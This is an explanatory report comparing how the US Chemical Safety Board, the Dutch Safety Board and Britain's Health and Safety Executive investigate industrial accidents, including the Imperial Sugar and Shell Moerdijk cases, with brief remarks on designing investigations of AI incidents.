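# Accident investigation in the Netherlands and Britain compared with the US Chemical Safety Board, and what it suggests for AI incidents

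## What does an accident investigation body do, and how does the US Chemical Safety Board do it?

An accident investigation body is a public organisation that works out why an accident happened and proposes changes to prevent another. Most countries that follow international civil aviation rules have a permanent body for aircraft accidents. Fewer have one for accidents at refineries, factories and chemical plants, and the countries that investigate these accidents do so in quite different ways.

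The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents at fixed sites and has no power to regulate or punish. It is a single-sector board, meaning that it is separate from the regulator and covers one industry. The Dutch Safety Board (DSB), or Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, is a multi-sector board. It is also separate from the regulators, but it investigates accidents and safety problems in almost any sector. Britain uses regulator-led investigations, in which its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), inspects sites, investigates accidents at them and may prosecute. These investigations also cover major hazard sites, which are plants and stores that hold enough dangerous material to fall under special accident-prevention rules.

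Any government faces the same design choice when setting up investigations of AI incidents, which are events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a convenient baseline because its founding law is short and separates investigation almost entirely from regulation.

### The work of an investigation body

Investigators start by gathering evidence, usually on a site where fire crews, company engineers, police and regulators are also doing their own work. They interview witnesses, collect damaged equipment, download process instrument records and reconstruct the sequence of events. They then look for causes, and good investigators look well beyond the part that broke. If a valve failed, they want to know why nobody had replaced it, who set the maintenance budget and whether any rule required an inspection.

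The body then uses the causes it has found to write safety recommendations, which are non-binding proposals for change addressed to a named company, regulator or standards body. *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), a white paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and its Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), points out that the more organisations a recommendation affects, the more evidence and effort the board needs to win acceptance for it. A company can rewrite its own cleaning schedule in a week, but a national rule takes longer to change. The body's last task is therefore to follow up on its recommendations by tracking the replies, judging whether they are adequate and pressing recipients who have done nothing.

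The white paper gives two reasons to doubt that companies will do all this well themselves, though in principle they could. Catastrophes are so rare that a single company has little practice in investigating them, and fear of liability discourages it from publishing what it finds. As a result, the operators of a similar plant elsewhere may not learn about the hazard until they have an explosion too.

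A no-blame investigation aims only to find causes and prevent recurrence, and leaves enforcement and compensation to others. A regulator asks whether the company broke a rule, a prosecutor asks whether someone committed a crime, and a civil court decides who owes money to the injured. This separation matters most when an important cause of the accident broke no rule. The CSB looks for causes whether or not they violated an existing requirement, and it also looks for hazards that no regulation covers.

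The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured more than 170, shows how far an investigation body's findings can differ from a regulator's. The CSB traced the accident to the way BP ran the company. Management measured and rewarded personal safety while neglecting the control of major process hazards, the site did not encourage people to report bad news, and senior executives had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, penalised BP for violations of safety rules, which would cover little of what the CSB found. Little (2019), in *The US Chemical Safety Board*, puts the fine at $50.6 million and doubts that a fine that size would change how such a company manages its plants.

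The CSB and regulators often investigate the same accident at the same time. On 26 May 2026 a tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot caustic solution, killing 11 workers. By September the CSB had found that the company left an unsafe tank in service (*CSB Finds Nippon Dynawave Left Unsafe Tank in Service*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). In November *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* (Barab, 2026) described the regulators' response to the same failure. The company must pay or contest a regulator's penalty, but it may ignore a CSB recommendation.

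### Why aviation keeps the inquiries apart

Aviation adopted this separation early. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that underlies the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets out how states investigate aircraft accidents. Its main principle is to prevent similar accidents, and it requires states to conduct any necessary criminal inquiry separately. *The need to establish consistent international safety investigation guidelines* (Vuorio, Stoop and Johnson, 2017) explains that this separation is meant to encourage every party to the accident to contribute. A mechanic who expects a prosecutor to see the interview has good reason to say as little as possible, so investigators may miss the information they most need.

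The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that built and registered the aircraft, and those whose citizens died, can send representatives. Including them slows the investigation, but Vuorio and colleagues think it reduces later quarrels over the findings and makes the recommendations easier to carry out. Recommendations usually follow within 12 months, and investigators can issue urgent ones sooner.

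An investigator kept separate from prosecutors can still be influenced by the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, originally had ties to the Department of Transportation, which also wrote the safety rules. According to AIChE/CCPS, Congress made the NTSB completely independent so that its investigations would also cover whether those rules were adequate and how well officials enforced them. Congress followed the same model when it created the CSB in 1990.

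Since then, national bodies have come to differ in what they cover. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish single-mode agencies, such as Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, from multimodal ones, such as the NTSB and its Canadian, Australian and Japanese counterparts, which cover several kinds of transport. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands have gone further and built multi-sectoral bodies. Cost explains part of the trend, because a small country may have a major air crash only once in many years and can hardly justify a full staff of investigators for air crashes alone. Disasters outside transport also pushed governments to widen the scope.

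The classification is helpful, but it sorts bodies only by how much they cover. HSE does not fit naturally into it, because HSE's most important feature is that it investigates sites it also regulates. A country can decide how much a body covers independently of whether to separate it from the regulator.

Vuorio and colleagues also caution that the NTSB and the CSB are models that will not suit every setting. Aviation developed its methods and trained its investigators over decades, and many countries have nothing comparable for chemical plants. Adapting a model from chemicals to AI should take at least as much care as adapting one from aviation to chemicals.

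### Four tests for comparing the designs

Calling an accident investigation body independent means little without saying from whom. A body may be free of the regulator but still depend on the industry for experts, or on the current government for its money and members. Vuorio and colleagues call for a mandate in national law, financial freedom and separation from all other government organisations, especially any that also promote the industry. Legal independence is the easiest of these to verify but the least informative on its own, because a legislature can leave an agency's mandate unchanged while giving it too little money to do its work.

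Breadth is the range of sectors and events a body may investigate. It includes whether the body may investigate near misses, or a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

Expertise means both knowledge of the industry and skill in investigation, and the same person does not always have both. Aviation agencies commonly keep a small permanent staff who know how to run an inquiry, and hire specialists when an accident requires them. The agencies must then find specialists who do not work for the company under investigation. This could be very difficult in a field where a handful of firms employ most of the people who understand the technology.

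Influence is whether anyone acts differently because of the board's work. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe the accidents that a recommendation prevented. Little credits the NTSB with an important part of the improvement in aviation safety over fifty years, but offers no measurement to support this judgement. He asks whether the CSB has done the same for chemical safety and leaves the question open. Counting the recommendations that recipients accept is a practical substitute, but a board can improve its score by recommending easy changes.

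### What the CSB's founding law provides

Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 but, according to the agency's *CSB Fact Sheet*, did not fund it until 1998. Nearly all of the agency's distinctive features come from one paragraph of that law, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6), which the CSB reproduces in *Legislative Authority*.

The President appoints the Board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. Appointments are based on technical qualification, professional standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors or toxicology. The President may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One member serves as chairperson and runs the agency day to day.

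The Board's central duty is to investigate, or have someone else investigate, any accidental release that results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and to report the cause or probable cause to the public in writing. Read literally, this makes an investigation of every such release mandatory. A further clause forbids the Board to forgo an investigation if a release killed or seriously injured members of the public, or could have caused substantial property damage or a number of deaths or injuries among the public. Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says* (2026) reported that the three-month moving average of releases notified to the CSB reached 13 in April 2026. An agency with so few staff would probably struggle to produce a full report on each one, though being allowed to have others investigate gives it some room.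 The white paper more realistically advises legislators to make investigation mandatory only for certain severe outcomes and leave the rest to the board's discretion.

The NTSB leads the investigation when a release is related to transport, and marine oil spills are outside the CSB's remit. The CSB may also study a hazard before any accident has happened, if there is evidence that the hazard exists.

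The CSB cannot require companies to follow its advice, but it has strong legal powers to gather evidence. After presenting credentials and a written notice, its staff may enter any property where a qualifying release occurred, inspect records, equipment and processes, and take samples. The Board can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, and subpoena testimony and documents. It can also order anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer questions in writing by a deadline. If a site's owner or operator refuses a request for information, the law treats the request as if it came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and either the EPA or the CSB's chairperson may enforce it.

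The paragraph does not give the CSB power to set safety standards, issue fines or close a plant, so the Code of Federal Regulations describes it as an "independent nonregulatory agency". One small exception is that the Board may make binding rules on the reporting of accidental releases, since it cannot investigate releases it does not know about. The EPA enforces those rules on the Board's behalf.

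Congress gave the CSB no regulatory power, but it required the head of the EPA and the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, to respond formally and in writing within 180 days when the Board sends them a recommendation. They must say whether their agency will start a rulemaking, issue an order or decline to act, and they must give reasons if they reject all or part of the recommendation. Neither agency has to agree with the Board, and the statute sets no penalty for failing to respond.

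Companies do not have even that duty. After a 2021 explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, the CSB sent recommendations to the owner, Yenkin-Majestic. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reported that Yenkin-Majestic had not answered the Board's letters, including one sent after the company pleaded guilty to a federal criminal charge over the accident.

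The law also bars the use of the Board's conclusions, findings and recommendations in suits for damages. The idea is close to the one behind Annex 13, but the protection is limited. The bar does not mention criminal cases or regulatory penalties, and it does not cover the records that the Board obtains. The same law makes those records available to the EPA, the Secretary of Labor, Congress and the public, with an exception for information whose release would harm a company's competitive position. On the face of the text, a plant operator who speaks to the CSB has no assurance that OSHA will never read the interview. The CSB conducts no-blame investigations in the sense that it assigns no guilt, but it does not shield what witnesses say in the way that aviation investigators try to.

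The wording is much firmer towards other agencies. No federal agency or court may review a CSB report. No official may require the Board to get approval for its recommendations, testimony or budget requests before Congress sees them, and the Board's members and staff take no direction from the EPA or the Department of Labor. This lets the CSB say publicly that an OSHA rule is inadequate or missing.

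### The conditions a board needs

The AIChE/CCPS white paper sets out what a country needs to establish a board of this kind. Legislation should create the board and make it independent of every inspectorate and ministry. It should have at least five members with varied technical backgrounds, and an odd number of them to avoid deadlock. A high official should nominate the members, a separate body, such as a legislature, should confirm them, and their terms should be staggered. The board also needs permanent expert staff, because members come and go. It needs a reliable way of learning that an accident has happened, clear criteria for choosing cases, and agreements made in advance with police and regulators about access to the site. The white paper also recommends keeping the findings out of private lawsuits, partly to secure the company's cooperation and partly because a small staff could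 otherwise spend its time in court instead of at accident sites.

Everything on the list is sensible, and much of it looks like a description of the CSB. American chemical engineers who wanted more countries to set up boards wrote it. They reasoned from the experience of existing boards and did not compare accident rates in countries with and without them. The list is therefore better evidence of what practitioners think makes a board work than of how much a board improves safety.

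The CSB is designed to have five board members, but it had only two in May 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). Congress has made the EPA's inspector general responsible for overseeing the CSB as well. A quorum is normally three members, but when fewer than three are in office, the quorum is the number in office. Two members can therefore still do business, but only if they agree. A single remaining member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, which the agency exists to produce. The Board has no say in filling its seats, and the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* includes the President's proposal to give it no funding.

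### Imperial Sugar, and a recommendation that outlived its own number

On 7 February 2008 the Imperial Sugar refinery at Port Wentworth, Georgia, blew up. Eight workers died at the scene and six more in hospital. The number of injured is 36 in one CSB document and 38 in another.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) traces the first explosion to a conveyor belt beneath the sugar silos, which the company had recently enclosed for operational reasons. Sugar dust built up in the air inside the enclosure until it could explode, and something ignited it. The explosion spread through the plant and set off a series of secondary explosions, fueled by dust that had collected throughout the packing building. These secondary explosions caused most of the destruction.

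Investigators never identified the source of ignition. This matters much less for prevention than it might for a court assigning blame, because a large plant will always have hot bearings and electrical faults somewhere, but the company could have controlled the fuel. The CSB found that the conveying equipment was not designed or maintained to keep dust from escaping and that housekeeping was inadequate. It also found that no regulation properly covered combustible dust. The independence the CSB takes from the NTSB model was useful here, because the regulatory gap was a federal regulator's responsibility.

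The Chemical Safety Board approved its report, *Imperial Sugar Company Dust Explosion and Fire*, at a public meeting in Savannah on 24 September 2009, about nineteen months after the explosion. The report lists eleven recommendations. Those to the company concerned the design of the rebuilt plant, a review of its other sugar facilities, housekeeping, training and evacuation. The Board also asked industry bodies to add combustible dust to their training and audits, and asked for insurers' risk engineers to learn about the hazard. In the eleventh recommendation, it called on OSHA to "proceed expeditiously" towards a comprehensive standard on combustible dust.

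The CSB had already asked OSHA for a general dust standard in November 2006, fifteen months before the explosion, in a study of dust accidents. It was the first time the CSB had made such a request, according to Safety+Health's *'Entirely preventable'*. The Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* on one of its recommendations reports that the study found 281 incidents in 44 states between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718. By 2009 OSHA had announced that it intended to write a rule, and the Board was impatiently asking it to proceed.

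OSHA did not issue the dust standard, but it did act on other parts of the problem. It revised its Hazard Communication Standard, the rule on how employers learn and pass on information about dangerous materials, as the 2006 study had recommended. It also took up enforcement and education on dust hazards. The Chemical Safety Board calls these efforts "noteworthy and important".

In July 2013 the Board announced a public vote on how to grade OSHA's responses to seven recommendations. Four were about combustible dust, including the Imperial Sugar recommendation, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Sunshine Act Meeting* (2013). The Board graded the responses "open-unacceptable". In a statement printed in ISHN's *OSHA gets a failing grade from CSB*, the Board complained that years had passed in some cases without a definitive answer from OSHA. The 180-day rule had evidently not produced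 one. The Board kept the recommendations open because OSHA had said at the meeting that it might consider action in the future.

Occupational Health & Safety's *Only One CSB Imperial Sugar Recommendation Still Open* (2016) reported that by February 2016 the only open recommendation from the CSB's Imperial Sugar report was its request that OSHA issue a dust standard. OSHA had practical reasons to act more slowly than Imperial Sugar. The company had just lost most of a refinery and had to rebuild it anyway, while a dust standard would have applied to many industries that had suffered no such loss. OSHA also had other rules to write with the same staff.

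On 31 May 2017, combustible dust exploded at the Didion Milling corn mill in Cambria, Wisconsin, killing five workers and injuring 14. That summer, OSHA stopped working on a dust safety rule, citing limited resources and other priorities.

The CSB did not publish its report on Didion until December 2023, and it again found a lack of regulatory coverage. The CSB notes that, without a general standard, the company was not required to adopt several of the relevant safety systems. OSHA's rule for grain-handling facilities does not require dust hazard analysis, investigation of earlier incidents or safety reviews when a process changes. This makes the Board's case for a standard plausible, but a mill that neglected dust control without a rule might have neglected it with one. Whether a standard would have saved the five people who died would have depended on inspection as well as on what the standard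 said.

With the Didion report, the Board replaced the Imperial Sugar recommendation and three related ones with a single, more detailed recommendation. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the new recommendation lists 13 elements that a standard should contain, including hazard analysis, building design and emergency response. The CSB now lists the Imperial Sugar recommendation as "Closed – Reconsidered/Superseded", although OSHA never did what the Board recommended in it. The number of closed recommendations is therefore an imperfect measure of the Board's influence.

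In February 2026, the Board renewed its appeal for a combustible dust rule with a video about Didion. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board renews call for OSHA standard on combustible dust* reported that OSHA had not started work on a rule, more than nineteen years after the CSB first asked for one.

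## How does the Dutch Safety Board investigate accidents in every sector?

The Dutch Safety Board (DSB), which works from a single office in The Hague, investigates plane crashes, refinery explosions and the government's response to a pandemic. Under Dutch law, police and prosecutors cannot obtain a witness's statement to the DSB without the witness's consent, a protection that the CSB's witnesses lack.

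### One board in place of many

The Netherlands used to have a separate investigation body for each kind of transport. Several of these became part of the DSB, including councils for shipping and aviation, a commission for inland waterways and a board for railway accidents, according to *Evaluatie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid* (Schelfhout, de Craen and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the Ministry of Justice and Security.

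When a disaster happened outside transport, the government appointed a temporary commission to investigate it. It had to do so twice within a year. On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede and killed 23 people, which the Oosting Commission investigated. In the first hours of 2001 a fire in a café in Volendam killed 14 young people, which the Alders Commission investigated. A temporary commission has to find staff before it can begin, and it disbands once it has reported, so the next one has to learn the work again.

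Parliament wanted a permanent institute with a broad view of safety and enough legal power that each new disaster would not need its own commission. The law creating the DSB took effect on 1 February 2005. The DSB replaced the existing Transport Safety Board, a temporary commission for defence accidents, and a disaster commission that was still being planned (Public Prosecution Service, 2008). It began covering seagoing ships later, because the government had to make new arrangements for disciplining seafarers before it could close the old shipping council.

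The merger has not ended separate inquiries. The DSB published three reports on the COVID-19 pandemic between February 2022 and October 2023, and parliament still opened its own inquiry. *The Dutch Safety Board*, by the British think tank Institute for Government, describes that inquiry as concerned with government decision-making and the role of the House of Representatives. Politicians evidently still want a forum for questions of responsibility, which the DSB is not allowed to answer.

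### What the DSB must investigate, and what it may

The *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (Staatsblad, 2004), the DSB's founding law, is a Kingdom Act, so it also applies in the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. The DSB's sole purpose under the Act is to prevent future occurrences or limit their consequences. An "occurrence" is any event that causes death, injury or damage to property or the environment, or that creates a danger of one of these. The DSB can therefore investigate near misses as well as accidents that cause harm.

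By law, the DSB may not investigate riots and other public disorder, action by the authorities to enforce the law, or the conduct of the armed forces in war. A minister can also stop an investigation for overriding reasons of national security. After an evaluation committee found the exclusion for public disorder unnecessary, the government proposed removing it. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, objected that the change was insufficiently justified and would complicate democratic accountability for public order. The government then dropped the proposal, as it explained in the memorandum *Wijziging van de Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid in verband met enkele aanpassingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2018).

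The DSB must investigate certain events in aviation, shipping, rail and industry. Most of these duties come from treaties and European law. In aviation, for example, it must investigate serious incidents as well as accidents, and on the railways it must investigate every serious accident.

For industry, the original rule is in Staatsblad's *Besluit Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2004), a decree that fills in the details of the Act. It requires the DSB to investigate without delay any "major accident" under the Seveso Directive, the European Union's law on major hazard sites, and the site's operator to report such an accident to the DSB. Staatsblad (2015) later defined a major accident as an event that arises from uncontrolled developments while a site is operating, involves one or more dangerous substances, and seriously endangers human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate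 or delayed, and inside or outside the site, and nobody needs to have died. An ordinary fall from a ladder there would not qualify, though the DSB could choose to investigate it.

The mayor and aldermen of each municipality used to be responsible for investigating major accidents. The government transferred this duty to the DSB because it wanted an independent investigator. A municipality investigating a disaster at a plant it had permitted would have to judge its own role.

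Outside these categories, the DSB chooses its own cases. It considers how serious the event was, how much an investigation might improve safety, the effect on society and whether somebody else is already investigating. Under the Act, it must decide within five days of an accident, with exceptions for groups of related events and for facts that emerge later. Ministers, provincial governors and mayors may request an investigation in writing. The DSB must answer within four weeks, a deadline it can extend once, and must give reasons if it refuses. The cases it has chosen include the risks of New Year's Eve and the collapse of a parking garage under construction at Eindhoven Airport.

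### Powers to compel

A DSB investigator may enter any place, with police help if necessary, but needs the resident's consent to enter a home. The investigator may demand information, copy documents, examine objects and take samples. Everyone must cooperate with the investigator's reasonable demands. People with a professional duty of secrecy, such as doctors, may withhold what that duty covers. Certain ministers may supply information on condition that the DSB does not publish it.

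The DSB can also hold a hearing and question witnesses under oath. Hearings are public by default, but the DSB must close one at the request of a witness who fears that public testimony could lead to a conviction, disciplinary action or a civil judgment. According to the DSB's presentation slides, people who must supply information have no right to silence.

Refusing to cooperate is a crime. According to the Institute for Government, the maximum penalty is three months in prison or a fine of a few thousand euros. The fine would matter little to a large chemical company, though a plant manager might take the prison term seriously. The power to enter with the police and copy records is probably more useful to investigators than either penalty.

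The Act as passed in 2004 also made it an offence for a company or private person to ignore a recommendation. Recipients had to tell the responsible minister what they would do about it, though they could reject it. Yenkin-Majestic broke no law when it left the CSB's letters unanswered, but a Dutch company that did the same would have risked a fine.

### What police, prosecutors and courts cannot use

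An operator questioned by the DSB about an explosion has no right to silence, even though a suspect in a criminal case about the same explosion may refuse to say anything incriminating. This would be hard to defend if prosecutors could read the operator's answers, so Dutch law keeps the evidence from the two inquiries separate.

Article 69 of the Act lists what nobody may use as evidence in criminal, disciplinary or civil proceedings, or as the basis for an administrative penalty:

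- statements that people made to the DSB, unless they expressly consent
- recorded communications between people operating a vehicle, ship or aircraft
- medical and private information about those involved, again unless they consent
- data from flight recorders, cockpit voice recorders and ships' voyage recorders
- opinions that investigators expressed while analysing the material
- documents that the DSB wrote, including its published report

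Prosecutors may not seize most of this material either. They can read the published final report but cannot use it as evidence in court. Nobody may call DSB investigators as witnesses or experts on investigations they took part in. DSB staff do not report crimes they discover in their work, except for a short list that includes perjury, obstruction of the DSB and certain grave offences that the code of criminal procedure obliges people to report.

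The Dutch bar goes well beyond the CSB's law, which protects only the CSB's own conclusions, and only in suits for damages. It also covers witness statements, and it applies in criminal cases and when regulators impose penalties.

The exceptions are narrow. Prosecutors may obtain operating communications and recorder data when investigating murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking or terrorism. Witness statements stay protected even then, except in a prosecution for lying to the DSB. "Manslaughter" is a slightly misleading translation of *doodslag*, which means intentional killing without premeditation. Causing death by negligence, a far likelier charge after an industrial accident, is a different crime and does not give prosecutors access to the DSB's files.

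Prosecutors can still investigate. The police can interview the same operator, who may then decline to answer, and can examine the same wreckage. The two organisations therefore have a written protocol on who examines which object, in what order, and how each returns it. The Dutch Safety Board explains in a 2023 brochure that police and judicial investigations support its work where possible, but that it gives them no information outside the listed exceptions.

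The DSB normally phones the local prosecutor's office to check whether a criminal investigation is also under way. The Public Prosecution Service acknowledges that people might suspect the call had prompted the prosecutor to act, and might then become less willing to report accidents. The protocol therefore allows the DSB not to call at first. The prosecutors accepted this rule to protect the DSB's source of information, even though it could delay their own work, which suggests that they took the problem seriously.

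Criminal and safety investigations can proceed side by side, as they did after flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. An international team of police and prosecutors looked for those responsible. The DSB investigated why a passenger aircraft had been flying over a war zone and recommended how airlines and states should handle that risk.

The protection makes things harder for victims, because an injured worker's lawyer can learn from a DSB report where the company went wrong but must then prove it from other evidence. The protection applies only in court, so parliament and the press can still use a report against a minister. In 2017 the DSB reported on a fatal accident with mortar shells during a Dutch military mission in Mali, and found faults in how the defence ministry had bought, stored and used the shells. The defence minister resigned on 3 October.

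### From the call-out to the reply

Investigators are on call around the clock. After a serious accident they go to the site, let the emergency services finish, and carry out a preliminary investigation. They first gather evidence that will soon be lost, such as traces, the positions of equipment and fresh memories. If an investigation is not mandatory, the DSB uses the preliminary results to decide whether to continue.

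Investigators next interview those involved, request data and documents, and reconstruct what happened. They send each interviewee a written report of the interview. They then analyse how the accident came about and look for what the DSB calls structural safety deficiencies, meaning weaknesses in an organisation or system that could cause further accidents. If they find an urgent danger, the Act requires the DSB to issue recommendations before the investigation ends. The DSB may abandon a voluntary investigation that it no longer expects to produce useful recommendations.

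The DSB sends a draft to the people, companies and authorities whose acts or omissions, in its provisional view, contributed to the accident. The Act gives them four weeks to comment in writing, and they must keep the draft secret. The DSB may leave its recommendations out of this version, which prevents recipients from negotiating over them before they are public. It must give reasons for rejecting a comment, and it publishes these with the final report. A company can therefore correct an error about its own plant, but the public can see if it tries to soften a finding.

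The final report is public, but it leaves out individuals' names and confidential manufacturing data, and it must not contain any presumption of guilt or liability. The DSB aims to publish within a year, though Schelfhout and colleagues found that meeting its target dates still needed attention.

Recipients of recommendations now have six months to respond and say what they have done. The 2004 Act originally gave public authorities six months, with possible extensions, and everyone else a year, but a 2020 amendment aligned the periods with European rules. The DSB assesses the replies together, publishes its reaction, and can open a new investigation into what recipients actually did.

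### Three members, outside specialists and a bureau

The Dutch Safety Board (DSB) investigates accidents in every sector, so its members cannot include an expert in everything. The DSB brochure *Increasing safety through investigation* describes the permanent members as people with wide administrative and social experience as well as knowledge of safety. The Act originally provided for five permanent members. Departures reduced the number to three, the government was satisfied with how that worked, and the law now allows three to five. The Crown appoints them by royal decree after hearing the DSB's view, and can dismiss them only for unfitness, incompetence or other serious personal reasons.

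Extraordinary members supply more of the sector knowledge. The government appointed four in 2013, partly so the smaller board would not lack expertise. They originally took part only when the DSB invited them to discuss a case in their field. Since the amendment, they may attend any meeting uninvited, so they can raise objections even when the permanent members did not know to consult them.

A bureau of about 70 to 80 people, two-thirds of them investigators, does the daily work under a general secretary who answers only to the DSB. The bureau includes military personnel for defence accidents. For many investigations, the DSB also appoints a supervisory committee of outside professionals, who comment on the work at several points.

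When the bureau lacks a skill, it can bring in experts from ministries, inspectorates or companies (the Public Prosecution Service gives Shell as an example), and the DSB remains in charge of their work. These experts receive an investigator's powers for the length of the case. The Act requires both the bureau's own staff and experts from ministries to disclose any interest in the outcome, and the DSB then decides whether they must step aside.

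### Shell Moerdijk, 3 June 2014

On the evening of 3 June 2014, explosions and a fire wrecked part of Shell's MSPO2 plant and injured two people. The plant, at Shell's chemical complex in Moerdijk in the south of the Netherlands, makes styrene monomer and propylene oxide, two raw materials for plastics. The DSB must investigate explosions of this kind at major hazard sites.

Operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, the solid material that speeds up the reaction inside the reactors. They warmed the reactors by passing ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the fresh catalyst. The ethylbenzene reacted, although Shell had believed it would not under these conditions. The reaction gave off heat faster than the flow through the reactor could carry it away, and the extra heat sped up the reaction. The pressure rose until the reactor burst.

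The organisational failure was that Shell's staff had treated ethylbenzene as harmless in this step for decades, so they did not look for a runaway reaction when they assessed the risks of a start-up. How well a safeguard against high pressure works depends on whether its designers anticipated how fast the pressure might rise. Operators who saw unsteady readings that evening had no reason to suspect what was happening inside the reactor.

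A company can follow its own procedure and still have an accident if the procedure is based on a mistake in chemistry. To find the mistake, investigators had to ask why engineers had believed what they did, and the protections for witnesses were written for this sort of question.

The DSB (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) published its findings in 2015 in the 210-page report *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk*. The cover photograph came from the police's national forensic team, so the police were also interested in the site. Under the law at that time, a company that received a recommendation had a year to tell the responsible minister how it would respond, and had to send the DSB a copy. The lesson applies to other companies too, since any company that changes a catalyst or a start-up procedure may be relying on an old test that no longer applies.

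### The Labour Inspectorate investigates too

Regulators still had to investigate major accidents, even though the DSB had a duty to investigate them too. The Dutch Labour Inspectorate, for example, investigates accidents at major hazard sites as part of enforcing the rules on safety at work. The 2004 decree required the DSB and the ministers responsible for the inspectorates to agree in advance how to share information and objects when the DSB and an inspectorate were examining the same event.

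The Inspectorate also investigates many more accidents. *Presenting RIVM's Publically Available Database of Dutch Major Hazard Chemical Accidents* (Kooi, Bellamy and Manuel, 2019) describes 330 accidents at Seveso sites that the Inspectorate investigated between 2004 and 2018, about 22 a year. Only around a tenth were serious enough that the Netherlands had to report them to the European Commission. The rest were mostly smaller releases and fires, which a board that also covers ships, aircraft and hospitals would be unlikely to choose to investigate.

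The Inspectorate's files record the violations connected with each accident and the enforcement that followed. The National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) also uses these files to break each accident down into a sequence of failed safety barriers, and it stores the results in a public database. In a preliminary set of 322 accidents, the early barrier that failed most often was the one meant to make equipment safe before start-up, which failed in 21 percent of them. In about half of the accidents, staff had no indication that conditions had moved outside their normal limits.

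No single investigation could have produced those figures. They also complicate the argument for independent boards, because the material for learning came from a regulator's investigations, which can lead to penalties. The DSB is strongest at finding out why managers made a decision and whether the Inspectorate itself overlooked a warning, and the files are presumably weaker on both.

In *Zelfregulering noodzakelijk maar geen casinospel* (2018), the Dutch safety foundation SMV called for the inspectorates that carry out safety and criminal investigations side by side to stop doing so. It also favoured new safety institutes, either one for each sector or a single one for all. If the government simply took safety investigations away from the Labour Inspectorate, however, someone else would have to examine the twenty or so accidents a year it now covers. The DSB in its present form could hardly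 absorb them, so the Dutch arrangement depends on both organisations.

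## How does Britain's regulator investigate accidents, and does prosecution delay the lessons?

When a refinery or factory explodes in Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigates and may also prosecute the company. Critics say that prosecution makes engineers at other plants wait for a trial to learn what went wrong. After the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in December 2005, HSE issued a warning to other sites about ten weeks later, but a full public account of the cause took more than five years. After a 2015 explosion at a wood mill in Bosley killed four people, a chemical engineer could not find an official report on the cause.

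### What inspectors may do

British safety rules were scattered and inconsistent until the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 introduced a more flexible system built on general goals, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025) by HMCPSI, the inspectorate that reviews the work of public prosecutors. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) opened on 1 January 1975 and enforces the Act in workplaces including factories, chemical plants, refineries, mines, farms, hospitals and offshore installations. Local authorities cover shops and most offices, and separate regulators cover railways and nuclear sites.

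HSE regulates major hazard sites jointly with an environmental regulator. Together they are the "competent authority" under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which Britain wrote to implement the same Seveso Directive that applies to Dutch sites. HSE's partner at Buncefield was the Environment Agency, and in Scotland it is the Scottish Environment Protection Agency.

Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any hour if the situation may be dangerous, and bring a police officer if someone is likely to obstruct the visit. The inspector can order people to leave the wreckage alone, take samples and photographs, copy documents, and dismantle, test or remove suspect equipment. The Act also allows the inspector to keep equipment so that it is available as evidence at a trial, among other reasons.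 The same equipment may therefore be used both to find out why it failed and to support a prosecution.

An inspector can also require anyone likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. No court may use those answers against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. The Act's wording does not extend this protection to the employer, so HSE could compel a shift supervisor to describe a broken alarm and then use the answer against the company. The Dutch bar on using witness statements protects the employer too. A British supervisor has less to fear personally than one who speaks to the CSB, but may still hesitate to give evidence against their employer.

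Section 14 of the Act covers investigations that go beyond enforcement. HSE may investigate almost any accident or situation if it considers this necessary for safety at work, even if another body enforces the rules involved. It can write a special report itself or authorise someone else to write one. With the consent of the responsible minister, it can also order an inquiry, which normally sits in public and may have powers to summon witnesses and hear evidence on oath. HSE decides how much of the report to publish, and when. British law therefore already allows an investigation that ends in a public report on causes, much like the CSB's, but section 14 does not oblige HSE to write or publish one.

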